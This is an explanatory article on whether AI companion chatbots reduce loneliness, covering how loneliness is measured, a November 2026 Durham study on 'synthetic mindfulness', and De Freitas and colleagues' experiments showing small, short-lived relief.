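# Do AI companions reduce loneliness? The November 2026 synthetic mindfulness study and the evidence around it

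## What loneliness is and how its change is measured

AI companions are chatbots designed for emotional support, friendship or romance. The user chats with a character that keeps track of earlier conversations, asks questions and is available at any hour. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes an interview with the chief executive of Replika, a popular companion app, and her investors, who all suggested that people use the app because they are lonely and that it makes them less lonely.

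Researchers who have tested that idea disagree. In November 2026 Durham University Business School announced a study reporting that companions reduce loneliness. The researchers credit "synthetic mindfulness", their term for a user's perception that a companion is attentive, non-judgmental and responsive. Other researchers find no lasting benefit, and some think that continued use makes loneliness worse. The findings differ partly because researchers have studied different kinds of loneliness, asked participants different questions, and measured changes over periods from a few minutes to many months.

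### Companions, assistants and their users

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, built mainly to help with tasks. De Freitas and colleagues separate assistants from companions by purpose, and name XiaoIce, Chai and Replika as companions. In 2024 they put XiaoIce at 660 million users, Chai at 4 million and Replika at 2.5 million. These figures are old for such a new market, and only the Chai and Replika figures are for active users.

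Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of adult American internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider their chatbot a friend. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet users in May 2026 to find people who use AI in this way, then surveyed 1,000 of them in detail (method statement, Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

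The Elon researchers call these people "AI companion users", although the products are assistants. Newsday reported that the category includes entertainment and relationship advice as well as romantic chats and connection when alone, so the 27% figure doesn't measure how many people turn to a chatbot out of loneliness. Almost 40% of adults under 50 fall into the category, more than twice the rate among older adults.

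A narrower question gives a lower figure. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, cite a nationally representative American survey in which about 25% of AI users said they had turned to AI for emotional support. Reports from general-purpose platforms put such support at only about 3% of all interactions. Both figures can be right if many people seek this support occasionally. Shi and colleagues argue that they often start by accident, as when a worker asks for help with a tense email and begins to vent about the colleague it is for. The number of people who might do this is also growing, since the Pew Research Center estimates that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier (TechSpot, *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*, 2026).

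### Loneliness, isolation and low mood

Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling that one's social connections fall short of what one wants. The definition goes back to the psychologists Perlman and Peplau, who in *Loneliness Research* (1984) trace the feeling to a mismatch between the relationships a person has and those the person needs or desires. The mismatch can be in the number of relationships or in their quality.

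Loneliness depends on the gap between the connection a person has and the connection they want, so a person can become less lonely by making a friend or by no longer wanting one. An AI companion might therefore lower loneliness by supplying some of the missing connection or by weakening the user's wish for human company. A loneliness score would fall in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from the score alone which happened.

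Isolation is the objective condition of having few social contacts, and it predicts loneliness only weakly. In *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004) compared the loneliness scores of 2,182 older Americans with their marital status, living arrangements, volunteering and other measures of isolation. People who were more isolated on any of these measures tended to be lonelier, but no measure explained more than 5% of the variation in scores. By contrast, Perlman and Peplau mention that old people with a lifetime of isolation are less likely to report loneliness than those who have had more social ties.

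Low mood is more closely related to loneliness. In the same American sample, loneliness and depressive symptoms correlated at .48 (on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so they share a little under a quarter of their variation but remain distinct. Perlman and Peplau describe research in which lonely students who were also depressed were dissatisfied with school, work and much else, while those who were lonely but not depressed were dissatisfied only with their social lives. Well-being is broader still, since it covers satisfaction with life as a whole. Evidence that chatbot users feel calmer or more cheerful is therefore not enough to show that they feel less lonely.

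How long loneliness lasts matters as much to the dispute over companions as how it is defined. State loneliness is felt at the moment or during a particular period. For example, someone who follows a partner to a new city may be lonely for the first few months because they know nobody else there. Chronic loneliness persists for a long time and across situations, as with a man who has had no satisfying relationship for years, through several jobs and addresses. Perlman and Peplau report one scheme that sets the threshold at two years. In a later encyclopedia article, *Loneliness* (1998), they add that people with long-lived loneliness are more likely to lack social skills and to blame fixed flaws in their own personality. A pleasant conversation could relieve state loneliness for an evening without improving those skills or changing that self-blame.

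The same article separates emotional loneliness, which comes from lacking an intimate attachment, from social loneliness, which comes from lacking a network of friends, neighbours or colleagues. A chatbot in the role of partner or confidant might ease emotional loneliness, but it seems less likely to give anyone a place in a community.

### From answers to a score

Researchers usually measure loneliness with a questionnaire, most often the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. The PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol*, an entry in a catalogue of research measures, reproduces the scale's third version in full. It has 20 questions, all beginning "How often do you feel", which respondents answer with never (1), rarely (2), sometimes (3) or always (4). Eleven questions are about disconnection, such as feeling left out. The other nine are about connection, such as feeling close to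 people, and researchers score these in reverse, so "always" earns 1 and "never" earns 4. Total scores range from 20 to 80, and higher scores mean more loneliness.

A person who answers "sometimes" to all twenty questions gets 3 points for each of the eleven about disconnection and 2 for each of the nine reversed ones, for a total of 33 + 18 = 51. If that person later answers "rarely" to three of the eleven questions about disconnection and changes no other answers, the score falls to 48.

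Scores on this scale are fairly steady. Russell's *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports a correlation of .73 between scores taken a year apart, so people who are lonelier than others one year tend to be lonelier the next. This steadiness makes the scale useful for studying chronic loneliness but much less useful for studying a 15-minute chat, because people are unlikely to change their answer about how often they feel left out in that time. To detect a change within one sitting, researchers need to ask how lonely the person feels right now, for instance on a line from 0 to 100.

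Twenty questions are too many for a telephone survey, so Hughes and colleagues cut the scale to three. Interviewers ask how often the person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Each answer scores 1 (hardly ever), 2 (some of the time) or 3 (often), so the total runs from 3 to 9. In a second sample of 229 people, the short score correlated at .82 with the long one. The short scale's weakness for studies of change is that scores cluster near the minimum, and a score of 3 cannot fall. The average among the 2,182 older Americans was 3.89.

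Other researchers ask a single direct question, "How often do you feel lonely?" *Single-item versus scale* (Chamberlain, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the three-item scale in 43,235 Canadians who had answered both. The two measures classed similar shares of people as lonely, 24% and 23%, which was likely because the researchers had aimed both cut-offs at the top fifth of scores. But the two lonely groups only partly overlapped. Both measures classed 14% of people as lonely and 67% as not lonely, while the remaining 19% were lonely on one measure but not the other.

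One reason for such disagreement is the word "lonely". Russell, Peplau and Cutrona (1980) warned that people might underreport loneliness to look good, because it carries a stigma, and the questions in their short form of the UCLA scale avoid the word. Men and women seem to react to it differently. Perlman and Peplau report that in one survey that used the word, women were more likely than men to say they felt lonely in all 18 countries, whereas the UCLA scale typically showed no difference between the sexes. The Canadian measures also covered different periods, since the direct question was about the past week and the three-item scale had no time limit.

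*Revisiting the cognitive and behavioral aspects of loneliness* notes that many items on the standard scales, which ask about loneliness indirectly, may capture things that accompany or predict loneliness instead of the gap between wanted and actual relationships. For example, a person can lack companionship and not mind. If one team uses a direct question and another uses a scale, their results can differ even if the chatbot had the same effect on both groups.

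### How researchers look for change

In a before-and-after comparison, researchers measure loneliness, let people use a chatbot, and measure again. A fall in the score is weak evidence on its own that the chatbot helped, because people who sign up on a bad day tend to feel better later whatever they do, and some participants guess the purpose of the study and give the answers they think the researchers want. Asking about loneliness at the start makes the purpose easier to guess, so De Freitas and colleagues had good reason to measure it only afterwards in their sixth study.

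A control condition is what the comparison group does instead of talking to a companion, and it determines what a result means. In one experiment, De Freitas and colleagues compared talking to a companion with doing nothing, talking to another person and watching videos online. If talking to a companion reduces loneliness more than doing nothing for fifteen minutes, it has some benefit, but that benefit may be no greater than that of any pleasant distraction.

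In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to groups at random. With enough participants, the groups start out alike in personality, circumstances and loneliness, so a later difference between them most likely comes from what the researchers assigned. A trial can only show differences between the conditions it compares. Shi and colleagues describe a 28-day study of 981 people assigned to daily five-minute conversations with ChatGPT on personal, open-ended or non-personal topics. All three groups used the chatbot, so comparing them shows the effect of the topic but not whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Randomisation alone also doesn't show how an effect comes about (mediation), for example whether a chat raises self-esteem and the higher self-esteem then lowers loneliness.

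People in surveys have chosen for themselves whether to use a companion, which makes the results closer to ordinary life but harder to interpret. De Freitas and colleagues cite a survey in which students who used Replika were lonelier than the average student. Replika may have made them lonely, or lonely students may have sought it out. The second possibility is called selection, which means that users and non-users already differed before the users started.

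To help determine whether companion use affects loneliness or loneliness affects companion use, researchers survey the same people at intervals and check whether either one predicts a later change in the other. This establishes an order of events but does not rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that leads someone to download a companion and then, over the following months, to grow lonelier.

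### The size of an effect

With one team scoring loneliness from 20 to 80, another from 3 to 9 and a third from 0 to 100, raw points are no use for comparison. Researchers convert them into an effect size, most often the one called d:

d = difference between two average scores ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. If loneliness falls by 6 points on a scale where scores have a standard deviation of 30, the effect size d is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve and the 6 points are the difference between a companion group and a control group, the average companion user is less lonely than about 58% of the controls. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

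On the three-item scale, the standard deviation among the older Americans was 1.34, so an effect of 0.2 equals 0.27 of a point. The average would fall by that much if 27 out of every 100 people moved one answer down one step, for example from "often" to "some of the time", and the other 73 did not change.

Subtracting the change in a control group can shrink an effect considerably. Suppose loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 30. If companion users drop by 6 points and controls by 4, only 2 points can be attributed to the companion, and d falls from 0.2 to about 0.07. Dividing by a different standard deviation can make d larger. Some researchers use the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is smaller than that of the scores when people keep roughly the same rank from one measurement to the next. If scores before and after a chat correlate at .9, the changes have a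 standard deviation of about 13, and the same 6-point fall gives a d of about 0.45.

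## The November 2026 study and what it claims

Varqa Shamsi Bahar, an associate professor of marketing at Durham, and three colleagues set out to explain why some AI companions appear to make users less lonely while others don't. They argue that the difference depends on how users perceive the companion. When users find it attentive, non-judgmental and responsive to their needs, they feel that they belong and think better of themselves, and both feelings are associated with lower loneliness.

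Durham University lists the paper, "AI Companions and Loneliness", as a 2026 advance online publication in *Psychology & Marketing*, with Golossenko, Kim and Jaakkola as Bahar's co-authors. The three co-authors work at Cardiff University and the University of Manchester. This account is based on the study's press release of 2 November, *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, not on the paper itself. The newswire ResponseSource distributed the release for BlueSky Education, a public relations firm. The release is a short summary for journalists, and its only figures are the numbers of studies and participants.

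### Five studies and 1,447 participants

The team ran one qualitative study and four quantitative ones, with 1,447 participants in total, 868 in the UK and 579 in the US. In qualitative research, people describe their experiences in their own words, often in interviews, while in quantitative research they give answers that researchers can turn into scores. The researchers examined what participants used AI companions for, how the AI performed and how participants experienced the interactions.

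The paper's full title includes the words "conceptualizing and operationalizing synthetic mindfulness". Operationalising an idea means finding a way to measure it, in this case probably by asking users to rate a set of statements about the companion. Developing such a questionnaire requires its own participants, to check that people understand the statements and answer them consistently. The number of people who provided data on loneliness may therefore be well below 1,447.

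The four quantitative studies had at most about 360 people each on average, and they may not all have measured loneliness. An experiment that split 360 people into two equal groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3, and slightly less than an even chance of detecting d = 0.2. The team could easily have missed a small effect in any single study, though combining the studies would help.

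### Synthetic mindfulness

Suppose a woman tells her companion that she has quarrelled with her sister again. She may find it attentive if it brings up the quarrel she described last week, non-judgmental if it doesn't scold her for shouting, and responsive if it lets her vent when she wants to, instead of listing ways to apologise. Another user might find the same replies canned. Synthetic mindfulness is the user's own judgement, so it can differ between two people with the same app. Users may therefore be part of the reason some companions seem to help and others don't.

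Mindfulness usually refers to how a person directs their own attention. Hähnel, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Meditation training and non-native language training both reduce older adults loneliness*, describe it as attention to the present moment, with an open heart and without judging or reacting. In their trial with 137 retired people in France, 18 months of meditation training reduced loneliness, and so did 18 months of English lessons. According to *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies*, mindfulness programmes for lonely people aim to help them notice and accept their own unhelpful thoughts linked to loneliness, which may reduce distress and make it easier to be with others.

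Bahar and colleagues keep the attention and the absence of judgement but treat them as qualities the user perceives in the companion. A user whose mind wanders and who judges herself harshly could still rate her companion as highly mindful. She would not have learnt to be mindful herself, and she might lose the benefit if she deleted the app.

The term also doesn't imply that the companion is aware of anything. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes chatbots' empathy as simulated, a product of probabilistic patterns in language. A chatbot can produce a fitting reply without caring about the user, and it may seem non-judgmental because it has no disapproval to hide. The Durham explanation requires only that the user perceives attention, so it could be correct even if the chatbot experiences nothing.

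Maurich Novelli and colleagues, however, say that fluent and apparently empathic replies lead people to treat the system as a social being, which they consider misleading and potentially risky, particularly for vulnerable users. Bahar's team credits much the same impression with relieving loneliness. That impression is also close to feeling heard, which De Freitas and colleagues made central to their explanation, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

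### From perception to lower loneliness

Under the proposed explanation, perceiving an AI companion as mindful reduces a user's loneliness by strengthening their sense of belonging and raising their self-esteem. Belonging grows because the user feels accepted, valued and connected, and self-esteem rises because the user feels worthy of attention and emotional investment.

For example, a man who has just moved abroad may tell a companion about his first week at work. If it asks about his colleagues, he may feel that someone is on his side, which is a form of belonging. He may also feel that his life is worth asking about, which could raise his self-esteem. Either feeling may make him mind less that he has nobody to eat lunch with. The two can occur separately, since a companion that only praised him might raise his self-esteem without making him feel connected to anyone. Separate tests are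 needed to show whether either feeling explains the effect.

The chain explains why some companions do better than others, but it doesn't show that companions reduce loneliness. Suppose that users who find their companion mindful average 40 on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, and users who don't average 50. That difference fits the theory, but its meaning depends on how lonely similar people with no companion are. If they also average 40, the mindful companions have done nothing for loneliness and the others may have made it worse. If they average 50, the mindful companions may have helped and the others made no difference. The release doesn't mention a comparison group without a companion.

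### "Reduce", "may reduce" and "associated with"

The main claim appears in the release in several versions of differing strength. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues developed a seven-point scale for such wording in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), which compared 462 British university press releases with the papers behind them. Statements of correlation, such as that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, are near the bottom of the scale. "Might increase" ranks higher, and "increases" is at the top. On that scale, the Durham wording ranges from correlation to the strongest kind of causal claim.

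| Place in the release | Wording | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "reduce loneliness" | Unconditionally causal |
| Opening sentence | "may reduce loneliness" | Conditionally causal |
| Account of the findings | "reduced loneliness through two key pathways" | Unconditionally causal |
| End of that account | "associated with lower levels of loneliness" | Correlational |

The headline is also broader than the findings. It refers to AI companions in general, while the body of the release attributes the reduction in loneliness to companions that users perceive as mindful.

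The difference between "reduced" and "associated with" matters because a correlation here would have several possible explanations. If people who rate their companion as more attentive are less lonely, the companion may have relieved their loneliness, or people who already feel connected may judge a chatbot more kindly. High self-esteem could also explain both the ratings and the lower loneliness, since people who have it may expect a warm reception from anyone, including a chatbot, and may already be less lonely.

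*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) applied a standard to press releases under which direct causal wording suits experiments, while "may" and "associated" suit correlational evidence. By that standard, "reduced" is justified if Bahar's team changed how mindful a companion seemed to randomly chosen participants and then found less loneliness among them, but it is too strong if all four quantitative studies were surveys. The mixture of wordings could be accurate if the team ran both experiments and surveys, or it could be a writer's attempt to avoid repetition.

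One sentence on the study's design would have settled the question, but the Durham press release doesn't include one. Adams and colleagues added such sentences to press releases, for example a statement that an observational study could not show that wine caused cancer. They found no evidence that the additions reduced news coverage.

Press releases overstate findings often enough to justify some caution about the headline. Sumner and colleagues found that 33% of the main claims in releases about correlational research were more strongly causal than the claims in the papers. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, compared 61 releases about a brain disease linked to repeated head impacts with the papers' abstracts. They gave words such as "reduce" 2 points and "associated" none, and 39 releases scored higher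 than the abstract. Their method is crude, because "may reduce" scores the same as "reduce", and neither team examined research on AI companions. These figures can't show whether the Durham headline goes beyond the paper.

Careful wording only partly protects readers from mistaking correlation for causation. Gershman and Ullman found that people infer a cause even from the phrase "is associated with" (*Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, 2023). A reader who saw only the most cautious sentence in the release might still conclude that companions relieve loneliness.

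### Details missing from the release

The release gives no effect sizes, so the difference in loneliness could be anything from trivial to large. It also omits the name of the loneliness scale, so it is unclear whether the team could have detected relief after a single chat. The choice of scale also affects the evidence for the proposed chain. If the team used the UCLA scale, which includes questions about connection, the scores would overlap with a measure of belonging, and the two would be related whatever the companion did.

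It is also unclear which of the studies, if any, randomly assigned people to different conditions, or what those conditions were. The researchers may have had participants chat with a more or less attentive companion, asked them to read about a companion and imagine using it (a common method in consumer research), or surveyed existing users about their own apps. An experiment with imagined chats could show that people expect an attentive companion to make them less lonely, but it would be weak evidence that real use does.

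The length of use is missing too. If participants chatted for ten minutes, the results are about momentary relief. If they had used a companion for a year, the results are more relevant to lasting loneliness but harder to interpret, because people the app didn't help may have deleted it long before the survey.

These are gaps in the release and not known faults in the paper, which may report every one of these details.

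### The researchers' advice and warnings

Bahar thinks companions may be particularly helpful for state loneliness. His examples are moving to a new place and feeling that the people around you don't understand you during political turmoil in your home country. It is unclear from the release whether the team compared state with chronic loneliness or whether he was interpreting what participants described. State loneliness often fades with or without an app, so a control group is especially important for testing this claim.

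He recommends that companions have a temporary role and complement human relationships instead of replacing them. He compares them with books, television programmes, nature and music, which people have long used to feel connected when they had no company or didn't want any. The comparison is modest, since few people would expect a novel to cure chronic loneliness. The release has no results on whether a companion does more for a lonely person than a novel would.

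The researchers advise designers to add features that strengthen belonging and self-esteem, and to build in protections. They warn that users who form deep attachments can find it harder to tell what is real. Some users may come to prefer AI companions to people and become more isolated. *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in the same journal, which likewise found that emotionally intelligent companions can improve users' mental health but may damage their relationships.

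"Attachment" has a stricter meaning in psychology than in everyday speech. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots but did not have enough evidence to show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The Durham warning doesn't depend on either, because a person can neglect friends for a chatbot without meeting a clinical definition.

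Bahar wants a companion's role to be temporary, but a companion that makes users feel accepted and valued gives them a reason to keep coming back. The release includes no specific protections, so it gives designers no guidance on how to discourage long-term reliance without weakening the sense of belonging that is meant to help.

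## The view that companions relieve loneliness

The best evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from four experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants after exclusions. People in the companion groups chatted for 15 minutes at a time with a friendly chatbot the researchers had built, then rated how lonely they felt at that moment. In every experiment, they were less lonely than before the chat, or less lonely than a comparison group. The relief was fairly small and seems to have mostly worn off by the next day.

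The team ran the experiments between April 2023 and May 2024 on OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models. They released a working paper in 2024, and the *Journal of Consumer Research* published a revised version in 2026. The revised version renumbered the studies, so Study 3 in the working paper became Study 2.

### Loneliness in chat logs and app reviews

Before running any experiments, the researchers looked for signs that lonely people already use companions. In Study 1 they examined 3,201 conversations from two days on Cleverbot, a companion app launched in 2008. They trained a language model to flag messages about loneliness and checked the flagged messages by hand. Users mentioned being lonely in 4.9% of conversations. The conversations that the model flagged had a median length of 23 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the others. The share of users who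 were lonely is probably higher than 4.9%, since many lonely people would not mention it.

In Study 2 the team collected App Store reviews of five companion apps and of ChatGPT. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika reviews but only 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews. Replika reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave the app an average of 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 from other reviewers. The pattern was the same for the other apps.

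Lonely users rate companions highly, as one would expect if companions help, but De Freitas and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as proof. Lonely people may simply rate the apps more generously.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

For Study 3, the team recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned each to one of five activities. One group talked to "Jessie", a chatbot instructed to be creative, interesting and very talkative. A second group talked to the same chatbot but was told it was a person. The other three groups talked to another participant, watched YouTube, or spent 15 minutes alone with their thoughts and no devices. Before and after the activity, participants rated their agreement with three statements from the short UCLA loneliness scale, such as "I feel left out", which gave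 a score out of 100.

| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change | Size of change (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot posing as a person | 32 | 42.70 | 32.83 | −9.87 | 0.30 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 | 0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 | 0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 | 0.15 |

The chatbot clearly did better than sitting alone without a phone, by almost 12 points. But that is a weak comparison, because sitting alone made people lonelier. That increase accounts for about 5 of the 12 points, and only 7 come from the drop in loneliness in the chatbot group.

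YouTube is a fairer comparison, since people already use it to cope with loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot worked and YouTube didn't, because the fall in loneliness was statistically significant in the chatbot group and narrowly missed significance in the YouTube group. Comparing those two results doesn't directly test the difference between the groups. The chatbot's advantage was 3.7 points, and the test results in the working paper imply a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. Study 3 alone is too small to show that talking to a companion is better than watching videos.

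The same problem affects the best-known result, that the chatbot was on par with a human. The two falls in loneliness differed by less than half a point, but the margin of error was more than 6 points, so either the chatbot or the human could have been noticeably better. The human was also a stranger doing the same paid task, and a chat with a close friend might have helped much more.

The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, which left 296. Losing half the sample can invalidate an experiment if the people who remain are those who responded best. Here, the main cause was probably a confusing question. Participants had to identify what kinds of questions they had answered, and 74% of those excluded chose "Neither of the above is true". The correct answer was that they had first predicted their feelings and then reported them, but they had also reported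 their loneliness before the activity. When De Freitas and colleagues included everyone who had failed this question, all the results remained significant and in the same direction.

Another exclusion is harder to correct for. Only 37% of the people who talked to the chatbot posing as a person believed it was human, and the researchers dropped the rest from the analysis. Those who believed it may have had an unusually good conversation, or may be more trusting in general. Assignment to the group was also not fully random, because people who were supposed to talk to another participant joined it if no partner appeared within a minute. The group's 10-point fall is therefore poor evidence that companions would work better if users thought they were human.

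### A caring companion and a neutral assistant

Any conversation might make someone feel less alone, whether or not the chatbot is friendly. Study 5 tested this with 1,381 people, who spent 15 minutes with one of three chatbots built on GPT-4. The first was Jessie, now instructed to be caring and friendly without being overly enthusiastic. The second was an assistant that helped with any topic in formal, concise language and offered no emotional responses. The third converted units, did basic arithmetic, corrected grammar and declined everything else.

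Loneliness fell by 8.73 points with the companion, from 36.26 to 27.53, and by 2.10 points with the assistant. It did not change significantly with the limited bot. The fall with the companion had an effect size of d = 0.30. The difference in change between the companion and the limited bot was only slightly larger, at 9.24 points. De Freitas and colleagues nevertheless report it as d = 0.50, because they divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes instead of that of the scores.

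Like sitting alone, using the limited bot is dull, which makes it a weak control. Users spend fifteen minutes asking it to convert miles to kilometres, and it refuses to talk about anything else. But it did not make people lonelier, so its dullness alone can't explain the companion's advantage. The assistant is a more demanding comparison, and the companion still beat it by 6.6 points, with a much larger sample than in Study 3.

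Besides being warmer, the companion had a human name and appeared to be "writing", while the assistant was called "AI assistant" and displayed "Processing your request, please wait". Some of the companion's advantage may come from these cues, though the researchers attribute it mainly to feeling heard, based on a mediation analysis. The assistant was also colder than many commercial ones, so the 2.10-point fall may not apply to people who chat with ChatGPT. The fall also doesn't show that regular use of assistants helps, since Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that ChatGPT users became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks.

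Talking to a companion also involves putting feelings into words and being distracted from them, and either can help on its own. In the journal version, De Freitas and colleagues report that self-disclosure and distraction alone do not explain the benefit. At a seminar in October 2025, De Freitas said that in his team's comparisons, chatting had reduced loneliness more than journaling, which involves disclosure, and more than YouTube, which provides distraction. This evidence addresses the YouTube problem better than Study 3 does.

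By contrast, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) found no significant difference in loneliness between talking to ChatGPT and journaling. Researchers in Singapore had 52 students talk to ChatGPT as a friend for five minutes each weekday evening in one week and keep a journal in another. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier experiment. The students had much shorter chats and answered the loneliness questions only at the end of each week, so the study didn't measure the change from before a chat to just after it. With 52 people, it could also have missed a small difference.

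Readers who see these results in the press may think the effects are much larger than they are. In *Can AI make us less lonely?*, an essay for a general audience in To Vima, De Freitas writes that loneliness fell by 24 "percentage points" with the companion and 6 with the assistant. These figures are percentages of the starting scores. With the companion, loneliness fell by 8.73 points from a starting score of 36.26, which is a 24% drop. A fall of 24 points on a 100-point scale would be nearly three times as large.

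### Participants who guess the aim

In Studies 3 and 5, participants rated their loneliness before and after the chat, which may have revealed the studies' aim to them. The first rating also drew their attention to loneliness, which wouldn't happen when a person opens an app at home.

In Study 6, De Freitas and colleagues dropped the first rating. They randomly assigned 713 people to the companion or the limited bot and asked about loneliness only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.62 in the companion group and 36.91 in the other, an effect of d = 0.40. With that many people assigned at random, the two groups were probably about equally lonely beforehand.

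The first rating probably explains little of the relief in the earlier studies. If it had caused much of that relief, the difference between the companion and the limited bot should have shrunk in Study 6. Instead, the difference was 11.3 points, compared with 9.6 points between the same two groups' final scores in Study 5.

Some participants in Study 6 may still have guessed what it was testing. Someone who has just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot that asks about their day is probably more likely to see the point of a question about loneliness than someone who has been correcting grammar. Participants' expectations in Study 3 offer some reassurance. People about to talk to the chatbot predicted an average of 43.56 on a measure that combined feeling lonelier and less connected, and afterwards they reported 34.46. If they were only repeating what they had expected, the two numbers should have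 been closer, though they might still have wanted to please the researchers.

### A week of daily chats

One chat can only show immediate relief, so in Study 4 De Freitas and colleagues asked people to talk to the companion for 15 minutes a day for seven days and rate their loneliness before and after each session. This version of Jessie ran on GPT-4 and kept a short summary of what it had learnt about the user, so it could bring up earlier conversations. A control group only rated their loneliness once a day. The week was completed by 314 people in the companion group and 362 in the control group.

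Loneliness averaged 36.64 before a session and 30.74 after it, a fall of 5.90 points (d = 0.20). It fell significantly on each of the seven days. The drop was largest on the first day and then stayed about the same, so the effect did not wear off as the novelty faded, at least within a week. People who sent more messages tended to get more relief, perhaps because talking more helped or because they kept talking when the chat was going well.

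#### Unequal dropout

Anyone who missed a day had to leave the study. The companion group lost 23% of its members and the control group 14%. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since the companion group spent about 20 minutes a day on the study and the control group less than two. But people who found the chats useless may also have been more likely to quit, which would make the companion look more effective than it was.

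The researchers matched people in the two groups by age, sex and similar characteristics and compared them again. They also repeated the analysis with the dropouts included. Both checks gave similar results. The first adds little evidence, because two people of the same age and sex can feel very differently about a chatbot. The second is more useful, although it includes no ratings from after people dropped out.

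A rough calculation suggests that dropout can't explain the relief after each session. Even if all 92 people who left the companion group would have got no relief, the average fall in loneliness would have been about 4.6 points (5.90 × 314 ÷ 406). The chats would have had to make the dropouts much lonelier to cancel the effect.

#### The fall in the control group

The control group did not talk to a companion, but its loneliness also fell by about 1.4 points a day, or more than 8 points from the first day to the last. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have experienced the daily questions as caring. Participants may also have become less inclined to report bad feelings as the questions grew familiar.

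The fall in loneliness over the week in the companion group does not show a lasting benefit, whatever caused it. The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2024), in an article also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, puts the fall at 17 points with the companion and 10 without it, which leaves 7 points for the companion. The 17-point figure seems to compare loneliness before the first chat with loneliness just after the last one. If so, the 7 points roughly equal the benefit of a single session and do not show that the benefit built up over the week.

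Comparing the two groups on the same day gives a better estimate of the immediate effect. Averaged over the week, people in the companion group were about 5 points less lonely after their chats than people in the control group. The difference was statistically significant on four of the seven days. On day 3, the companion group averaged 31.81 after chatting and the control group 34.99, a difference that could be due to chance. The average relief was therefore real but modest. The control group had no 15-minute activity, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a companion from that of any pleasant break. Study 5 separates the two better because it included a neutral assistant.

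#### Whether relief lasted until the next day

If the benefit of a chat lasted overnight, the companion group should have started the next day's session less lonely than the control group. The working paper's main text gives the control group's average for only three days (37.13 on day 2, 34.99 on day 3 and 33.12 on day 5), but De Freitas's essay makes it possible to estimate the average for the whole week. He writes that companion users were 14 "percentage points" less lonely than the control group, again meaning per cent. Their average after the chats was 30.74, which is 14% below about 35.7, so the control group must have averaged roughly 35.7 over the week.

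The companion group's loneliness score averaged 36.64 before its sessions, about 1 point higher than the control group's. People who had talked to the companion every day arrived about as lonely as people who had never talked to it.

The companion group's average includes the first day, when nobody had chatted yet, but this changes little. If the full relief of 5.9 points had lasted until the next session, the group's scores before a session would have been that much lower than the control group's on six days out of seven. Its average for the week would have been about 5 points below the control group's, at 30.6 instead of 36.64. The difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 4 points, so this comparison is imprecise. A small part of the relief could have lasted overnight, but probably not all of it.

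The same figures make it less likely that participants guessed the study's aim and, to help the researchers, exaggerated their loneliness before each chat so that it would appear to fall afterwards. If they had, those scores would have been well above the control group's, unless some lasting relief happened to cancel out the exaggeration.

Study 4 also had a third group, who never used the companion and only imagined doing so. They predicted an average fall of 4.37 points per session, compared with the 5.91 that users reported. De Freitas and colleagues treat the gap as evidence that people underestimate companions. But the gap is small, and people could predict most of the effect without talking to the chatbot, so it is also possible that some users reported the relief they thought they were supposed to feel. The larger gap between expectation and experience in Study 3 is harder to explain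 this way.

### A claim about momentary relief

The researchers worded their claim more carefully in the journal than in the working paper. They wrote in the working paper's abstract that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", which could mean that people were less lonely by the end of the week. They wrote in the journal that it provides "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the comparison with the control group much better.

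De Freitas (2026) writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the benefits continue through a week of daily use but "do not accumulate across sessions", and he calls the result "acute rather than durable relief". His co-author Stefano Puntoni told Knowledge at Wharton that long-term use needs more research and could be harmful if people come to rely on machines in place of human relationships.

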